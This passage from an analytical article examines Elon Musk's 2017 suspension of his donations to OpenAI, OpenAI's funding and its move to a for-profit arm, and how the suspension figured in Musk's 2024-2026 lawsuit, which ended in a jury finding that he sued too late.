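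OpenAI said that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations", but it did not give an amount.

Musk testified that he knew of no critical expense that OpenAI had left unpaid. He may well be right, but that is partly because other people paid. OpenAI was also used to having little cash. At the end of 2016, when Musk's money was arriving as expected, it had only enough for two months at that year's rate of spending, but unlike after the suspension, it could count on another $5 million.

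A note in Brockman's journal is better evidence for Musk's side. According to OpenAI, he wrote in November 2017, with two installments missing or about to be, that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He was drafting what to tell Musk, so he may have been trying to make OpenAI sound less dependent than it was. He could also have had no immediate use for more money and still worried about making payroll a few months later. Still, he would have been unlikely to write that sentence in his own journal if he thought the suspension was crippling the research.

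OpenAI's growth afterwards fits the note. Spending rose 80 percent in 2018. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, written before the money stopped, Sutskever planned to grow from 55 staff to 120 by January 2019. OpenAI reported 113 employees for 2018 on its Form 990, which counts everyone who worked there at any time in the year. The actual headcount was therefore somewhat lower, but there is no sign of a hiring freeze. The suspension seems to have caused a few anxious months and a rush to find bridge funding, but lasting damage to the research is hard to find.

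### From 70 percent of the cash to 29

Musk said he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions", according to Brockman's notes of their November 2017 meeting. Musk also complained that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

Altman testified that he contributed $3.75 million when the nonprofit started, Bloomberg reported, and OpenAI's 2016 figures support this reasonably well. OpenAI reported $13,784,637 in contributions that year, including a non-cash gift of $3,784,637 valued as a loan balance, according to Civic Intelligence. It also recorded $34,637 of interest. Subtracting the interest from the gift leaves exactly $3.75 million. Altman almost certainly lent OpenAI the money and then forgave the debt.

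That leaves exactly $10 million in cash gifts for 2016. The Tribune describes a gift of the same size that year from the Musk Foundation to YC.org, which passed it on to OpenAI. So Musk seems to have supplied all the cash donations OpenAI reported for its first year. OpenAI received another $33.2 million in 2017, bringing the two-year total to $43.2 million. Musk's share of that total was a little under two-thirds by the end of 2017, and it would have been higher in early November, before the year's last gifts arrived.

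Based on the same numbers, the installments seem to have been less regular than "$5 million per quarter" implies. If only $10 million reached OpenAI in 2016, about $15 million must have arrived in the first five months of 2017. YC.org may have passed some of the money on late.

From 2016 to 2020, Musk's $38 million was about 29 percent of the $133.2 million in contributions. The true share may be slightly lower, because OpenAI does not seem to have counted his 2016 rent as a contribution. From 2018 on, he paid only rent, which was roughly an eighth of contributions in those years. His importance depended on timing, because he paid for most of OpenAI when it had almost no other donors and cut back to rent just before it found more.

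### The 2018 fundraising drive

In November 2017 the founders had told Musk that they would try to raise money for the nonprofit. Their goal for 2018 was $100 million, and they raised just under $50 million. The main donors named at trial were:

- Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation
- Fidelity Charitable
- Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve
- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz
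- Amazon Web Services
- Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX

Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds, so grants listed under its name don't identify the original donors. Musk was a client, and some of the money it gave OpenAI may have been his rent payments for the organization.

The $50 million also overstates new giving in 2018. According to *Schedule O*, a supplement to OpenAI's tax return, $20 million of it came from an unnamed donor who had promised the money in 2017. New gifts in 2018 therefore came to about $30 million.

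The early pledge, though, put OpenAI in a better position during the suspension. By the end of 2017, it had been promised as much as Musk's installments provided in a full year. According to OpenAI, Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraise in mid-January 2018. The $50 million was two and a half times what he had been giving each year.

Musk's absence may still have cost OpenAI donations. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that Musk's departure raised questions about OpenAI's funding and that people wondered whether he "would take a vengeance on us or something". Nobody can say how much more the fundraising drive would have raised if Musk had stayed on the board and kept donating, so it is a poor test of how much a nonprofit could have raised.

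### Did the suspension lead to the for-profit arm?

Altman testified that Musk cut off funding and left OpenAI with little time before its money ran out, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He said that he and Brockman raised about $50 million, far less than the hundreds of millions and eventually billions they needed. In his account, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary after Musk resigned. This order of events does not by itself show that the funding cutoff led to the subsidiary.

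The founders wanted a for-profit before Musk suspended his funding, so the suspension cannot have caused the plan. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that hardware would cost up to $10 billion, and Brockman proposed that OpenAI convert to a for-profit in 2018.

The sums don't fit either, since at $20 million a year Musk would have needed 500 years to give $10 billion. In December 2018, more than a year after the last installment, he emailed the others that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

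In January 2018, months after the suspension, the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens that would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to the idea in mid-January but withdrew his support by the end of the month, when the others had also soured on it. In March, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he planned to "launch a new commercial venture". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

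Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at trial that OpenAI could have stayed with philanthropy, and pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit." Stanford is a weak comparison for a three-year-old laboratory, since it has had more than a century to build up alumni donors. But Altman's $200 billion is a figure from 2026, and OpenAI needed far less in 2018. A nonprofit with Musk's full support might have raised a few hundred million dollars and put off the decision for a year or two, but I know of no evidence that it could have raised billions.

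The suspension probably affected who ended up in charge of OpenAI more than it affected the organization's finances. Musk had been OpenAI's main source of cash, but the others managed without him after he stopped paying, at least for a year. By the time they set up the new company, he had no seat on the board and no shares in the company.

OpenAI announced the subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It could sell stakes to investors but capped the return they could earn. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, equal to 200 of Musk's installments.

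## How the suspension was argued in court, 2024 to 2026

### The claims that reached the jury

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. He and his AI company, xAI, eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took up the claims about Musk's donations first and postponed the rest, which were mostly antitrust claims.

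When jurors heard the case in April 2026, Musk had two claims left against OpenAI in this phase. The main one was breach of charitable trust. He argued that OpenAI held his gifts for a stated charitable purpose and broke that trust when it moved its staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company. The other was unjust enrichment, a claim that the defendants had kept a benefit at his expense and should return it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted up to $134 billion, which he said would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

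The judge let Musk drop his fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case*. That made the suspension less central, because Musk no longer had to show that he believed what Altman and Brockman told him about the nonprofit in late 2017. He still had to show that his gifts came with terms in order to prove a breach of trust.

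### Musk's account

Musk said he had given his money only to fund a nonprofit. He stopped giving when the other founders seemed ready to turn it into a startup. After they reassured him, he gave over $10 million more.

The 2017 document that best supports Musk's case is his email of 20 September, in which he complained that he was providing free funding for a startup. He would have had no reason to complain if he thought his gifts could properly pay for one. But he had given about $27 million by then, and a donor has to set the terms of a gift by the time he makes it. The email therefore could not attach conditions to those gifts, though it can help show what he thought they were for.

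Musk's lawyers also had evidence from before his first payment. In 2015 Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he was wary of funding a project that might take "the wrong direction". A few weeks later, Altman told Musk that he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk started giving after this exchange, so it could plausibly have set a condition on his funding. But "governance" could refer to who ran the organisation as easily as to what kind of organisation it was.

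The order of events in 2017 is harder for Musk to explain. He held back the August installment while he was asking for a majority of a for-profit company, and in mid-September, with the money still on hold, Birchall registered such a company on his instructions. In his deposition, Musk said that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled" and that the others really wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". If he suspected this in August, it is odd that he spent three more weeks bargaining with them over a company. A suspicion that began around 20 September would fit the events much better, but by then he had been withholding the installment for about three weeks.

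Altman reassured Musk in writing that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Zilis passed on similar messages from Brockman and Sutskever. Until January 2018, Brockman kept telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", according to the judge's January 2026 order on FindLaw. This was less than the firm commitment Musk had demanded, and he never restarted the installments.

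Musk said in his deposition that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was". But he continued to pay only the rent, which he had kept paying even in the weeks before anyone reassured him. The $10 million is therefore weak evidence that the assurances changed his mind, though it does show that he was still willing to support the nonprofit. When he resigned from the board in February 2018, he wrote that he would continue to pay the rent and support OpenAI "in spirit".

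The later rent payments may have been Musk's best candidates for a conditional gift, because by then he had told the founders in writing that he would not pay for a startup, and they had told him they were happy with a nonprofit. He had paid all of the $5 million installments before the quarrel, when no such exchange had taken place.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit as long as he controlled it. They said he attached no conditions to his donations, used the money as pressure, and sued years later because he had become a competitor.

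This fits August well. The others had just refused Musk control, and both Brockman's testimony and Birchall's email describe money held back until the others decided. Altman's testimony about how short of money OpenAI became adds less. It helps show that the suspension put pressure on the founders, but not why Musk ordered it.

OpenAI's account is weaker for events from the afternoon of 20 September onward. Within an hour of sending his email, Musk told the others that it was not an ultimatum to accept the terms they had been discussing. Someone using money to win a majority stake does not normally withdraw his own offer. The two extra board seats that OpenAI says he wanted in October would suggest that control was still at issue, but the evidence for that demand is OpenAI's own account.

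Musk's interest in a for-profit is also weaker evidence than OpenAI claimed. He could have accepted a company that had a charitable purpose and operated alongside the nonprofit, and still objected to the one OpenAI set up in 2019. But his interest is hard to reconcile with the strict version of his case, in which he would never have let OpenAI be anything but a nonprofit.

OpenAI had a strong argument on written conditions, because even Birchall could not describe one. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Eddy overstated this, since Altman's own email supports Musk on the reassurance. Musk's lawyer Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman. On the suspension, at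 least, OpenAI hardly needed jurors to believe him, because its most useful evidence came from Musk's own messages and from Birchall's.

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk had asked the judge to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case went on. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. Marc Toberoff, another of his lawyers, said the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". She replied that it was "just a lot of money" to give "on a handshake", Fortune (2025) reported.

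On 4 March the judge refused the injunction. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but she thought it was a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). Although there was no written agreement, she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" the founders had sought his money on specific commitments, Courthouse News reported.

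The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves. The founders' reassurances in 2017 supported Musk's case, but evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself that year weakened it.

She was not sure that a trust existed, but wrote that if one did, the balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", meaning that it would be fairer to grant an injunction than to refuse one, because Altman and Brockman had promised at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. The Obsolete Newsletter quoted this passage and took it to mean that she would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing, the legal right to sue. That reading confuses standing with her actual condition, the existence of a trust.

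The judge thought the question was urgent. She agreed with Musk that irreparable harm follows "when the public's money is used to fund a non-profit's conversion", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). She offered him an early trial on the trust claim, and Toberoff said he would accept.

### Could a donor sue?

On 15 January 2026 the judge refused OpenAI's request to end the case before trial. She decided Musk's right to sue as a matter of law. On most of the other disputes she only had to decide whether a jury could reasonably side with him, so her order is not a finding that he was right about them.

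Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court ruled that other people with a "special interest" in a trust could also sue to enforce it. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had endowed at UCLA, after the university failed to appoint anyone qualified.

OpenAI argued that a settlor, the person who creates a trust, still had no general right to enforce it. That was the rule in the Second Restatement of Trusts, an influential 1959 summary of American trust law. The Third Restatement allows settlors to sue, and the judge held that California courts follow it.

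The UCLA donor had an agreement that set conditions and would have moved the money to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet them. Musk had no such agreement, but the judge thought he had a similar interest because he could advise his donor-advised funds. That comparison seems strained, since the right to advise covers money still in a fund, not money the fund has already paid out. Her ruling did not depend on the comparison, because the newer rule gives a settlor standing anyway.

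OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in his donations when he handed ownership of the money to the funds and YC.org. Its lawyers relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court ruled against a donor who complained that his fund charged excessive fees.

The judge thought Musk's case was different from *Pinkert*. Pinkert had sued his own fund over fees, and he had never reserved a right to advise on the money that paid them. Musk was suing the charity that received the grants, and he had used his right to advise by recommending those grants. She added that the trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished cases about restricted gifts. That point helps Musk only if his gifts were restricted, which the two sides disputed. She also worried that many charitable trusts would go unenforced if donors lost their right to sue by giving through an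 intermediary.

### Terms and reliance

Under the Third Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general because the open-source and nonprofit terms he claimed only repeated its own mission.

The judge replied that a donor's purpose can overlap with the charity's. Someone who gives money to a hospital to support medical research creates a trust, even if the hospital already does research. A completely unrestricted gift would not have supported Musk's claim. He had to persuade a jury that he had attached a condition, but the condition did not have to go beyond OpenAI's founding papers.

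Musk's fraud claims, which he had not yet dropped, depended partly on whether he had relied on the founders' assurances. OpenAI quoted his testimony about being swindled to cast doubt on whether he trusted the founders. It also pointed out that he had given most of the money before they made the statements he complained about. The judge said that this affected the damages or the deadline for suing, not whether the statements could be fraudulent.

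The judge left the jury to decide whether Musk had relied on the founders' statements, because they had repeatedly reassured him and he had then donated millions more. She did not separate the rent from the installments in that part of her ruling. If the fraud claims had gone to trial, OpenAI could have answered that he had only kept paying the rent, which he had never suspended.

### The deadline

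Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. His trust claim had a three-year time limit, so he would lose that claim if he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021.

Musk said he had stopped the installments in 2017 because he suspected the others, which made it awkward to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue. He answered that they had reassured him and that he did not realize what they had done until around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the companies announced in January 2023.

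In January 2026 OpenAI proposed two dates by which Musk should have known of the alleged wrongdoing. One was 2017, because he already suspected a swindle, and the other was 2019, because the founders had by then told him about OpenAI LP. The 2017 date fit the fraud claims best, since they were partly about promises made that year. It fit the trust claim much less well, because OpenAI had not yet created the for-profit subsidiary or moved anything into it, and Musk could not have discovered a breach that had not happened. After he dropped the fraud claims, the suspension probably mattered to the deadline for suing mainly as background, because his distrust gave him more reason to look closely at what his partners sent him later.

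Altman emailed Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When the press covered the launch, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off date, Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

Musk's lawyers replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little about it. The draft announcement described a company whose investors "should never expect a profit", though OpenAI had set the cap on their profits above $250 billion. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit.

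The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before he sued. He made his last payment in September 2020.

Jurors had to answer three questions about the deadline first, according to *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (Swift, 2026), published before they began deliberating. On 18 May 2026, they unanimously answered these questions in OpenAI's favor in less than two hours. They found that Musk had known of the conduct before 5 August 2021, according to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026). The verdict form, which The Decoder published, shows that they answered no other questions.

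Gonzalez Rogers told the court she had "always said" she would accept the advisory verdict, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. Neither she nor the jurors are reported to have tied the finding to a particular event. The messages from 2018 to 2020 could support it even without the suspension.

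So no one decided whether Musk's gifts carried conditions. Jurors also never reached OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival. That defence might have led them to consider what he wanted in 2017.

### After the verdict

The jury found only that Musk had sued too late. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, nevertheless told Daily Journal that it had found Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Musk called the result "a calendar technicality", which is closer to the finding, though courts have filing deadlines partly because memories fade.

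Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest of the case, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that, as of 26 May, Musk's team was preparing for the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims.

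The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so on appeal Musk would have to challenge the judge's own decision that he sued too late. If he won on that point, a court would still have to decide whether his gifts carried conditions, and OpenAI could argue again that a donor in his position had no right to sue.
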